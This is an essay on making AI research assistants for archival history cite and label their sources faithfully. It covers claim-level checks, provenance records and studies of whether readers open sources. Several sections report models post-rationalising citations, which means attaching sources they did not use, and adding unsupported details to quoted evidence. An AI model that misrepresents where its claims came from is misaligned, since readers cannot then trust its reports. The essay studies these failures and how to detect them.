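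1. Software splits the answer into single claims. "Herrera, a free cigar maker, entered the prison in 1840" contains three: he was free, he made cigars, and he entered in 1840. Onweller and colleagues split reports into sentences with ordinary software instead of an AI model, so the same report always gives the same result.
2. The assistant looks for a passage that supports the claim, starting with the cited one and then trying everything else it retrieved.
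3. A second model tests for entailment. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepted the passage would have to accept the claim too.
4. The assistant keeps the label, changes it, rewrites the sentence or deletes it.

Simple text matching is enough to check quotations, and it takes little computation. *EVis+* (2026), a system that draws insights from scientific literature, includes an audit of 1,338 passages that it presented as quotations. Although the audit ignored differences in capitals, punctuation and hyphens, only 24.1% of the passages matched the source exactly. Another 41.9% were at least 90% similar, 26.8% were paraphrases, and 7.3% had no adequate match. An assistant that relied on the model's quotation marks would have mislabelled about three quarters of these passages.

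It is harder to test whether a quotation supports the whole claim than whether the quotation is genuine. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about four medical guidelines and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%, and GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest, at 13.2%.

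Most failures were small additions to the source. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant patient from the twelfth week. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose, but not the starting week. Less often, a model strengthened the guideline's recommendation, applied it to more patients, or turned an association into a cause.

Zhang and colleagues then had another model look for better quotations in the sections each model had read. This raised Claude Opus 5's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the evidence was in those sections, but Claude Opus 5 had quoted too little of it. An assistant should therefore search again before it deletes a claim or changes the label to "from training". The 85.1% depends on the judgment of one model, which both chose the new quotations and decided that they were sufficient. The questions also came from the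 guidelines, so an archive with gaps would be a harder test.

### Five sentences about a prisoner

Suppose a user asks about Tomás Herrera, an imaginary prisoner whose records have the same fields as the Havana registers. The assistant retrieves two entries. The first, from March 1840, lists Tomás Herrera, "libre, tabaquero", aged 28, accused of theft. The second, from November, lists a Tomás Herrera with the same trade, aged 29, accused of vagrancy. In the transcription, the field for what became of the prisoner is blank in both entries.

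| Draft sentence and label | Result of the check | Revised sentence and label |
|---|---|---|
| The register describes Herrera as "libre, tabaquero" (free, a cigar maker). Quoted. | The Spanish words match the March entry. | No change. |
| He went to prison in March 1840 for committing a theft. Paraphrased. | The entry lists theft only as an alleged offence. | He entered the prison in March 1840, accused of theft. Paraphrased. |
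| In November he was back, accused of vagrancy. Paraphrased. | The name and trade match and the age fits, but neither entry mentions the other. | A man who was probably Herrera entered in November, accused of vagrancy. Inferred. |
| Slavery was still legal in Cuba at the time. Paraphrased from the March entry. | The entry contains the word "libre" but nothing about the law. | Same sentence. From training. |
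| The registers do not record what became of him. Not found. | A second reading of the November page finds a note in the margin. | A note beside the November entry records that man's death in December. Paraphrased. |

An ordinary entailment test should catch the problems in the second and fourth sentences but could easily miss the one in the third. If the software reduces that sentence to "Tomás Herrera entered in November, accused of vagrancy", the November entry fully supports that claim. But the words "he was back" add the inference that both entries describe the same man, so the software has to list that inference as a separate claim.

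Only a second reading of the page can correct the fifth sentence, because the transcription left out the note. Without one, the assistant should write only that it found no outcome in the transcriptions of two entries. The revised sentence also depends on the third sentence, because if there were two men called Tomás Herrera, the user still doesn't know what happened to the first.

### Correct citations that the model did not use

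The citation didn't support the sentence about slavery. If the March entry had happened to mention that slavery was legal, the citation would have passed every check, even though the model had taken the fact from training.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful, it must also refer to a document that the model received and that had a causal effect on the statement. A model that answers "Berlin" to a question about the capital of Germany may have taken the answer from the cited document, or it may have produced the answer from training and then picked a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The two answers look identical. Citations added in a separate step after the writing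 are unfaithful by design. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the same fault in legal reasoning, where a model can cite a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on.

An unfaithful citation does more harm to a reader who relies on the assistant to have read the documents than to one who only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital, who is harmed little. A model that repeats the usual account and cites whatever agrees with it is likely to miss a document that contradicts it, which may be the one a historian is looking for.

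To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from a model's answer into a different document and asked the question again. A model that had used the original document should have kept citing it. Command R+, a model designed for retrieval-augmented generation, cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% when the answer already cited it for something else.

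Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control and found a flaw in the last of these measures. An answer that already cites a document for another reason will usually cite it again, whether or not anyone has added words to the document. For relevant but uncited documents, the control did not lower the rates, but they were much lower than in 2024. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, moved its citation in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 2.9% on a set using other web pages.

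In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model gave the same answer but cited the episode. They concede that a model that cites such a passage could be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the added words are now in it.

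In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a test that avoids this ambiguity. They changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the new date must have used the passages, and one that repeats the old date must have relied on training. Six small open models relied on training for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify. The four largest attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as they did to the others.

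The rate depended on how far the date was moved. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it was 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it moved by more than a century. Some of the claims counted as memory may therefore come from cases where the model used the passage but rejected an absurd date. In about a quarter of cases, the same model gave the altered date, added the one it had learned in training and noted that the source seemed wrong. A historian would welcome that answer because it separates the date in the document from the model's doubt about it.

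Entailment tests were no better than chance at finding the claims that came from training. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from training picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is true in ordinary use, where no test of support can expose an unfaithful citation, but it doesn't fully explain their result. They had removed the original date from every passage, so a good test should have detected the mismatch. Their main test instead scored the claims from training slightly higher than the claims from the passages, which suggests that the test was weak.

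van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied parts of its internal calculations from one run into the other. The decision to add a citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The part of the model that formed the answer had surprisingly little influence on it. This is one small model answering one-fact questions, but it fits the Batman example, where a few matching words were enough to attract the citation.

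### Attempts at a remedy

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for citations that pass two tests. The model should no longer give the same response when the cited text is removed (necessity), and it should give the same response from the cited text alone (sufficiency). This raised citation scores by up to 5.3 points on one benchmark. Abbas and colleagues found that such tests only weakly distinguish claims drawn from a passage from those drawn from training, since a model can often produce the same date from another passage or from memory.

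Training models to give correct answers doesn't seem to help either. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained this way from Qwen2.5-7B. Two had about the same rate of unfaithful citations as the original model, and the third was slightly worse. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words, but they haven't tried it.

The best detector that Abbas and colleagues found compares how strongly the model predicts a particular date with and without the passages. Given one claim from training and one from a passage, it ranks them correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is still too weak for labels. At best, 45% of its warnings were right. It also measures whether a model could have produced a claim without the passages, not whether it did. One model could produce 220 claims without the passages, but it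 followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

For now, an assistant can establish that a passage supports a sentence, but not that the sentence came from the passage. The label "Paraphrased" should therefore mean only that the passage supports the sentence. Having the model choose quotations before it writes gives somewhat more assurance about where a sentence came from, because the model then has little else in its context.

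### When the assistant should not answer

The "not found" label works only if the model abstains when it has no basis for an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions that models answer from training. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's responses, excluding correct answers, that are wrong answers rather than declined questions. The lowest rate in its *All evaluations* is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

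The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not how much it knows. A model that answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest gives 15 wrong answers and declines 10 questions. A model that answers 50 correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest gives only 2 wrong answers but declines 48. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but that ranking doesn't measure how often it guesses. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%, so a model can have a low rate without being a leading one.

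Older rates aren't comparable with current ones because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions from the test that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. In the firm's overall index, accuracy on this test counts for twice as much as not guessing. A developer who wants a higher ranking therefore has more to gain from teaching a model facts than from teaching it to decline.

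An archival assistant also has to recognise when the documents lack an answer that the model may have learned in training. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. The models gave that reply to 15% to 52% of questions, depending on the model and the dataset. Those figures don't measure how often the passages were actually insufficient, and an assistant that declines too readily will send users away from documents that could have helped them.

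### Can readers trust the labels?

When a model labels its own sentences, the labels are predicted text like the rest of its output. A model that cites a document because a name matches may label a sentence "paraphrased" for the same reason. Other software should therefore assign the labels where it can, using text matching for quotations and a separate model for paraphrases. Choosing a model from another developer would help, since two models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

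Confidence scores have the same weakness. They are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the fields scored at 90% are right. Until an archive tests this by checking a random sample of fields against the page images, a score of 90% is only the model's estimate. For a smudged age, "28 or 38" is more useful to a historian than "28, confidence 70%", because it gives the other possible reading.

Readers may also stop noticing labels if every sentence has one. A simple answer is to leave paraphrases with a supporting passage unmarked and label only the exceptions. Readers would also soon lose patience with wrong warnings. According to Abbas and colleagues, if failing to flag a claim that came from training is *c* times as harmful as a false alarm, warnings are worthwhile only when the share that are correct exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). This threshold is half if the two errors are equally harmful, and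 a quarter if a missed claim is three times as harmful. The right value of *c* surely differs between a family historian and a court.

Historians may object that "inferred" sounds like a criticism, when inference is most of what they do. One of Wineburg's historians read "her sister colonies" as an appeal for support at home, an interpretation that no passage states. An assistant that deleted every claim not entailed by a passage would lose such interpretations, which may be the most interesting part of the answer. The label should lead readers to examine the reasoning, so the assistant has to show its evidence for each inference, as the Havana database does for each reconstruction.

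Even when every sentence is labelled, an inference that runs through the whole answer can go unmarked. When the Havana team asked models to write biographies of prisoners, the models kept producing stories of adversity, striving and redemption, whatever the prompt. The registers mostly record reoffending, transfers, fever and release without comment. A biography could have an accurate label on every sentence and still make the prisoner a hero through what it put last. Sanjurjo plans to have students generate such a biography and then critique it by comparing it with the documents.

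## How should an assistant record and show where a claim came from?

Before Sanjurjo's students can compare an AI-written biography with the prison registers, they have to find the right entry among tens of thousands of pages. They need a provenance record of the steps behind each sentence, because a label such as "paraphrased" doesn't identify the entry. This record extends the archivist's account of who created and kept the register to cover what happened after somebody photographed the page.

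A good record lets a reader find the original, see the exact passage, learn who or what transcribed and translated it, and repeat any step that looks doubtful. Someone who knew that ChatGPT had transcribed Blevins's letter from Arizona would have a reason to check the baby's name, "Selia," against the page instead of assuming it was just unusual.

### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, is a general model for records of this kind. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a page image, a transcription or a sentence. An activity, such as transcribing, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. An agent can act on behalf of another, so an archive that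 uses an AI model to transcribe its letters keeps some responsibility for the result. A prompt can be recorded as a "plan", meaning a set of intended steps.

An entity has "fixed aspects", so changing one of them can create a new entity. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge can be two entities. Likewise, the versions of a transcription before and after a correction are two entities, the later a revision of the earlier, and the Havana team already keeps both.

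W3C also distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. If a painter mixes a colour but never applies it, people wouldn't normally regard the painting as derived from that paint. Similarly, a model can receive a passage but write a sentence from its training instead. The record should therefore list the passage as "used", and list the sentence as derived from it only where there is better evidence, such as an exact quotation.

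PROV can also describe where a provenance record itself came from. An assistant needs this because a model's account of its own steps is no more reliable than the labels it gives its own sentences, so the software that ran the search should write the log.

### A full record for one sentence

The draft about the imaginary prisoner Tomás Herrera ended with a corrected sentence: "A note beside the November entry records that man's death in December." The record for that sentence could look like this, though every detail is invented.

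| Step | Who or what did it | What the record keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A prison clerk, 1840 | Archive, shelfmark (Register 7), folio 112 verso |
| Scan | The archive, 3 May 2025 | Image identifier; region 310,2450,620,240 |
| First transcription | Model A, version 2, 12 February 2026 | The entry, with no outcome |
| Search | The assistant, 4 December 2026 | The query "Tomás Herrera" and the two entries it returned |
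| Second transcription | Model B, version 5, 4 December 2026 | "Tomás Herrera, libre, tabaquero, 29 años, por vago. Al margen: Falleció el 9 de diciembre." |
| Human check | A named historian, 4 December 2026 | Her decision to accept the second transcription after looking at the image |
| Passage | Text-matching software | Characters 63 to 90 of the second transcription: "Falleció el 9 de diciembre." |
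| Translation | Model B, version 5 | "Died on 9 December." |
| Claim | Model B, version 5, with its prompt | The sentence and the label "paraphrased" |
| Test of support | Model C, version 1 | The result: the passage supports the claim |

The four numbers in the region mark a rectangle on the page. It starts 310 pixels from the left edge of the image and 2,450 from the top, and is 620 pixels wide and 240 high. The numbers follow the format in the International Image Interoperability Framework (IIIF) *Image API 3.0*, a standard that libraries and archives use to deliver images. They go into the image's web address, so a link can open the marginal note alone. According to IIIF's training material, regions are fiddly to work out by hand, so it makes sense to have software do it. The metadata organisation DCMI lists an IIIF extension that marks how finely an archive has divided its transcribed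 text. If the archive keeps a region for every transcribed line, an assistant that cites a line can automatically show the right part of the page.

Pixel coordinates mark an exact region, but only in one scan. If the archive photographs the page again at a higher resolution, the same coordinates will mark a different rectangle. IIIF also accepts percentages, which still mark the right region when the image size changes, unless the new photograph is framed differently.

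Character positions have the same problem. They count from zero, and the second number is one past the last character. If somebody corrected "vago" to "vagancia" in the transcription, characters 63 to 90 would contain "en: Falleció el 9 de diciem". The record therefore has to identify the version of the text as well as the position in it.

### Citations with positions

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that does some of this for developers. It returns Claude's answer in pieces, each with a list of the passages that support it. Software first divides the documents into sentences. When Claude cites some of them, the software looks up the words and adds their location, a range of characters for plain text or pages for a PDF. The quotation is therefore copied from the document, and according to Anthropic a citation cannot point to a document or place that the developer didn't supply.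 This prevents invented references, but a cited passage may still support the claim only weakly.

The feature cites only text, so it can't cite a scan without extractable text. For the Havana registers, it could point to the transcription but not to the page. A developer can supply each transcribed line as a separate block and store the IIIF region for each block. When Claude cites block 12, the stored region then identifies the matching strip of the image.

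Developers can put a document's title and background information in separate fields, which Claude can read but cannot cite. This restriction particularly affects archives. If the folder heading "war crimes" were in one of those fields, Claude could use it to interpret the letter about Dr Weber but could not cite it in the resulting sentence. The heading should go into the citable text.

The feature reports a citation to page 1 as starting at page 1 and ending at page 2, because the range excludes the end number. A website that displayed both numbers unchanged would send readers to page 2, which the answer doesn't cite.

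### Finding a passage that is enough

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, start from a finished answer and look for a small part of the source text that is enough to reproduce it. They work with journalists who are building a statewide database of police use of force from more than 1.5 million pages. A model can extract an officer's name from a 35-page file in seconds, but the journalists often read the whole file to check the name.

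Suppose a model *L* answers question *Q* about text *T*, so that *L*(*T*, *Q*) = *A*. A selection of sentences *P* from the text is a verifiable provenance if *L*(*P*, *Q*) gives the same answer or an equivalent one. It is minimal if removing any single sentence changes the answer. A text of *n* sentences has 2ⁿ possible selections, far too many to test, so the BLIP system uses a faster method.

1. Software cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they match the question and answer together.
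2. It gives the model the best block, then the best two, and so on, until the model repeats its original answer. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a binary search.
3. It deletes sentences from what remains and keeps each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged. With longer selections it deletes one sentence, then two, then four, and goes back to one when the answer changes.
4. It repeats the third step until it can't remove any sentence.

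Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on five sets of 500 questions about scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, contracts and medical texts. With GPT-4o mini, BLIP selected an average of 2.8% to 11.3% of the text, depending on the set. This took 4 to 10 seconds and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly which sentences an answer came from, its selection reproduced the answer in only 65% to 79% of cases. BLIP's selections always reproduce the answer because BLIP keeps only those that pass this test. The researchers' experiment with tables is more informative because they knew in advance which rows contained the evidence. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of the questions.

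They also ran a study with eight people, who judged answers about a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial report. Participants saw BLIP's passages, passages from an ordinary similarity search, or no passages at all. They rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and the search results 3.1. They thought BLIP included the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the search. When given no passages, they typically tried two keyword searches and skimmed about 18 matches.

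The study had only eight participants, and it measured their opinions of the passages, not whether they caught wrong answers. One participant complained about a passage that identified John Smith as the "involved officer" and the "reporting officer". The model had named him based on that passage, but the participant was unsure whether he had used force at all. Participants also asked for a way to expand or shrink a passage.

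An answer can be wrong even if a passage reproduces it. If the model has misread the file, BLIP will find the sentences that lead it to the same mistake. The passage may also be the wrong kind of evidence. A model asked when a paper came out can find the right year in the paper's reference list, attached to a different work. For the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a minimal provenance could be just the number 3, because its average is also 3. A model that learned the answer in training might repeat it when given almost any sentence, so the test would be least useful for well-known facts.

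For historians, the smallest passage sufficient to support a claim would work better as a highlight on the full page, because they need to read beyond it.

### What a signature can prove

A reader who finds the scan of Herrera's entry on another website can't easily tell whether someone has edited it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for recording a file's history. A camera, scanner or editing program attaches a signed record, called a Content Credential, that can include when and where the file originated and any later edits. The record contains a hash, a short code that software computes from the file. Changing even one pixel changes the code, so a reader's software can detect whether the file was altered after signing.

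By signing its scans, an archive would extend Jenkinson's unbroken line of responsible keepers to copies circulating online. But the signature covers only the file, so an archive could validly sign a scan of a forged document such as the Donation of Constantine. C2PA states explicitly that a credential does not establish whether content is true.

The record may also have gaps. If someone crops the image in a program that doesn't support the standard, the crop may go unrecorded, and whoever signs the file next implicitly vouches for the crop. Anyone can remove the credential, though watermarks or fingerprints can help software find a stored copy. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. When an editor combines several files, the new file normally includes their credentials but not the files themselves, so a reader has to rely on the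 check the editor's software made at the time. The standard also has a field that marks actions performed by AI, which could identify an artificially coloured photograph.

### Keeping the evidence within reach

A record is of little use if its links stop working. IIIF lets an archive identify an image by a filename or by a permanent identifier such as an ARK, which is common in libraries and archives. An ARK is better because filenames tend to change when somebody reorganises a server. The assistant should save a copy of each web page when it cites it. Rao and colleagues could trace only the dead links whose pages somebody had already saved.

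Repeating a step is harder, because companies retire models and archives rebuild their indexes. A model can give quite consistent answers while it remains available. Lin and colleagues asked the same model each test question 50 times with randomness turned off, and the most common wording accounted for 93% to 99% of the replies on average. Once the model is retired, readers have only the record, so the record should include each step's output as well as its instructions.

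The same applies to conversations with a chatbot. CSU Channel Islands reproduces earlier advice, based on the *Chicago Manual of Style*, that a citation doesn't need a chat's web address because readers can't reach the conversation. The manual's 18th edition calls for the address of a publicly archived copy, according to College of DuPage's *Citing AI-Generated Content*. Massey University warns students in *AI platforms* that the address in their browser generally won't open for anyone else. Even a public link depends on the company that hosts it, so a researcher should be able to export the conversation as a file, with its sources and dates, and deposit it with their other research data.

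### Disclosing AI transcription and translation

Citation styles differ mainly in form. According to Okanagan College, Chicago style treats an AI chat like a personal communication, which is normally cited in a note and not in the bibliography. Trinity University's *Citing AI All Styles* (2025) recommends giving the prompt and version and indicating any editing. Modern Language Association (MLA) style uses the prompt as the title and the AI tool as the "container" in which it appeared, according to International Open University's *Citing AI*.

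These formats suit a quotation from a chatbot better than a transcription. A historian who quotes the note on Herrera's death is quoting the register, and a footnote that began "Text generated by" would put the model in the document's place. The footnote has to identify both:

> Royal Prison of Havana, Register 7, fol. 112v, marginal note. Transcription: Model B, version 5, 4 December 2026, compared by the author with the image. Translation: Model B, version 5, no human check.

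Professional guidance doesn't yet fully cover this use. The American Historical Association's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025) holds that acknowledging AI matters more than the format of the citation. Under its table of common tasks, students may ask AI for a summary before reading an article and needn't cite the AI, but they may never put an AI-generated reference in a footnote without checking the original. The table doesn't mention transcription or translation, and the principles are for teaching. In 2025 the association set up a two-year Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence in History Research and Publications to propose guidelines for research.

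The journal History Studies requires authors to declare which AI tool they used, its version, and why and how they used it. Genealogy's Star's *Guiding Principles for Responsible AI in Genealogy* (2025) quotes a coalition of genealogists that asks for disclosure when AI "materially influences" content, which surely covers AI transcriptions.

The most detailed policy comes from Polmanarkivet, a self-funded archive of six centuries of records on the Polman, Påhlman and von Pohlmann families, many in old Swedish and German handwriting. Each article that relies on an AI transcription or translation names the tool and model. The archive compares the output of Transkribus, a program for reading historical handwriting, with that of a language model, and treats disagreement as a reason to investigate. It flags translations it is less confident in, and publishes only a summary or paraphrase when its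 confidence is too low.

The rule on paraphrase is doubtful because a paraphrase can repeat the translator's mistake while giving the reader less to check. The archive would do better to print the original words beside it.

### Gaps, secrets and length

A provenance record cannot trace a claim that the model learned in training to its source. Lin and colleagues note that methods for connecting an answer to training data need access to the data, which developers often withhold. Polmanarkivet, borrowing a phrase from Leo Lo, calls information learned in training "memory without origin". The record for a claim from training can contain only the model, its version, the date and the label "from training".

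Privacy sometimes requires an archive to leave things out of the record, such as a passage from a restricted letter or a list of searches that reveals what a historian is working on. Polmanarkivet doesn't process donated material with AI without the donor's knowledge, and an assistant that sends pages to an outside company should meet the same standard. Older guidance from C2PA describes keeping a detailed record for internal cataloguing and publishing a redacted one. Where copyright prevents an archive from storing a passage, the archive could keep the passage's position and a hash of its text, so that anyone with lawful access to the document can confirm that the text hasn't changed.

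The more common problem is the record's length. If each sentence took ten steps to produce, a 30-sentence answer would have 300 entries, and hardly anyone would read them. In PROV, a simple link between two entities can stand for a longer chain, which software expands on request. An assistant could show the record in three layers.

1. Beside the sentence, it shows the document's name and date, with a label if the claim is inferred, comes from training or has some other problem.
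2. One click opens the part of the page image that contains the passage, with the transcription and translation underneath. A line below names whoever or whatever produced them, and tells the reader whether a person has checked them. From here the reader can open the whole page and the rest of the file.
3. The full record is a file to download, for an archivist tracing an error or a scholar depositing evidence with an article.

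The assistant must not show important doubts only in the third layer. If nobody had checked the note about Herrera's death, the assistant should tell the reader, right beside the sentence, that one of the two transcriptions didn't contain the note.

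## Do readers open the sources, and which designs lead them to?

Even when an assistant puts the page image one click away, readers may not open it. The largest records of whether people open sources come from web search. Since 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the results of many searches, with links to some of the pages they draw on.

### Clicks in web search

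Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the March 2025 browsing logs of 900 US adults who agreed to be tracked. When a search page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

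Pew repeated these people's searches in April and recorded the summaries that appeared then, which may differ from the ones they saw. It looked at no more than three links in each summary, so someone who opened a fourth would not have counted as clicking on the summary. The true figure may therefore be slightly above 1%.

A more serious problem is that Google doesn't show summaries at random. In Pew's data, they appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches of one or two words. A person who types a shop's name wants to reach its website, and would probably click more often than a person who only wants to know when the clocks change, even if Google showed no summaries.

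Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data with a statistical model that accounts for the wording of each query and how often each person tends to click, and the difference remained. For the simplest queries, the odds of a click were about half as high when there was a summary, and the gap narrowed as queries got longer. They make no claim about causes because people were not randomly assigned to see a summary.

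In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen randomly chose who would see summaries. More than 1,000 people installed a browser extension in early 2026, and for some of them it removed every AI Overview as the page loaded. Agarwal and Sen describe the set-up in ProMarket and report that they tracked people's behaviour for two weeks. When a summary appeared, people clicked on 39.8% fewer ordinary results, and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. The summaries didn't make people more satisfied with their searches. Pew's drop from 15% to 8% is a 47% fall, so much of it may well be caused by the summaries, though the two studies followed different people a year apart.

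Two marketing firms have published more striking figures, which are better treated as leads to investigate than as evidence. Search Engine Journal's *What AI Overview Click Data Reveals About Consumer Search Behavior* reports a GWI survey finding that 50% of people who use AI search every day click through to a cited source, compared with 14% of the least frequent users. This may be compatible with Pew's 1%, because GWI counts people and Pew counted visits. Someone who opens one source a week could truthfully report clicking on sources but would barely change the percentage of visits that include a click. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* repeats an estimate from the other firm, SparkToro, that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click.

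All of these numbers are an imperfect guide to research. Many web searches are for simple facts such as a shop's opening hours, and a historian writing a footnote has far more reason to open the source. But the typical summary in Pew's data was only 67 words long, and an archival assistant or deep research agent may write a full account that leaves the reader with fewer questions. A click also doesn't prove that anyone read the page. Still, the experiment makes it likely that some people who would have opened a document won't do so once they have a reasonable answer.

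### Citations raise trust even when nobody checks them

If few readers open the sources, citations may affect them mainly by being visible. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 people, who each asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered the questions, and the researchers cut each answer to three sentences. Each participant saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. The citations were either relevant web pages or pages taken at random from other participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon could cite a page about mortgages. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

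Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, so some people noticed the difference. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The researchers' software found the relevant pages by searching Google for the finished answers, so even those pages were not the answers' sources, and Wallat and colleagues would call all of these citations unfaithful.

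People checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, and checking meant only holding the mouse over the citation number until the web address appeared. Yet 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once. The percentages differ because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of people. GWI's and Pew's figures differ in a similar way, since GWI counted people and Pew counted visits.

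People trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted, and the experiment can't separate the two. Ding and colleagues had expected people to check the answers they doubted, on the theory that trusting somebody means you stop monitoring them. When people had checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra trust from a random citation may therefore disappear once people look at it, though the number of checked answers was small.

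Designers can make a quick check of a citation almost effortless by showing the source's name and date instead of a bare number. If "*Luxemburger Wort*, 3 January 1944" appeared beside a sentence about the liberation of Luxembourg in September 1944, the reader could see at once that the newspaper was published before the event. This catches only obvious mismatches.

### PaperTrail

More detailed evidence might make readers more careful. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits both the AI's answer and the source papers into single claims, then matches them. Green-blue cards beside the answer show which of the papers' claims it includes. Red cards show relevant claims it leaves out, which ordinary citations can't show. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

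Twenty-six NASA researchers used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary interface for another, in an order that varied from person to person. In the ordinary interface, they could click a highlighted sentence to see the source passage word for word. In one task, they edited a draft of about 300 words, written by Google's Gemini, that compared four papers on Mars exploration. In the other, they edited a draft that defended one of the papers against likely criticism from reviewers. They had about 20 minutes for each task and could question a chatbot about the papers or open the papers themselves.

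PaperTrail made them more cautious. On a scale from 1 to 7, their trust in the AI model averaged 3.68 after using it and 4.22 after using the ordinary interface. But they didn't edit the drafts any more heavily. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance on the draft as

reliance = 1 − *d*/*m*

where *d* is the number of words a person inserted, deleted or replaced, and *m* is the number of words in the longer of the two versions. Their software ignored changes to minor words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface, well within what chance could produce.

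Participants' comments explain part of this. More than half mentioned a lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, although answers to a set of suggested questions appeared immediately. On a laptop, the panels could be so cramped that a participant could read only a line or two at a time. Participants rated PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary interface, with averages of 4.48 and 5.05 respectively.

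The task also gave participants little reason to be thorough, since they hadn't chosen the papers and the drafts wouldn't be published. One participant said, "I did not have to actually read any of the papers", and considered the output close enough for the job. Others wanted to read or skim the papers before editing, as a careful historian would, although the tool was meant to make that less necessary.

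Martin-Boyle and her co-authors suggest another explanation: people may have trusted PaperTrail to warn them of problems and left the rest of the text alone. That could be sensible, but the study can't show whether it was, because nobody graded the edited drafts and the reliance score measures how much people changed, not whether they changed the right things. Polishing every sentence affects the score far more than correcting one badly wrong cost estimate.

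The ordinary interface already showed source passages, so the experiment compared detailed evidence with simpler evidence and did not test whether showing evidence makes a difference at all. Its 26 participants were also too few to reveal a small effect. The researchers excluded 12 other people who had finished the study, including some who rushed through without using either interface's features. Such people may be more common in ordinary use.

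### Opening the document at the right passage

Other designers have tried to make the evidence quicker to find. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) places a GPT-4 summary next to the doctor's note it summarises. When a reader points at a phrase in either text, the software highlights the matching passage in the other. A summary phrase with no link may have no basis in the note.

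Twenty people, most of them from a patient and family advisory council, completed the study. They answered questions about other patients' notes with and without these links. When the summaries contained real errors by GPT-4, people answered correctly 70% of the time with the links and 12.5% without them. They were also faster with the links, taking 1.8 minutes on average instead of 2.9. When doctors had checked the summaries beforehand, accuracy was 90% with the links and 75% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

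The 12.5% is striking because people had the note as well as the summary in both cases, and a typical note was only about 300 words long. The questions were deliberately tricky, and people had to choose every correct option. Still, having a short source was not enough for most of them, and they were about as confident in their answers without the links as with them. A reader with a 40-page court file would need the links even more.

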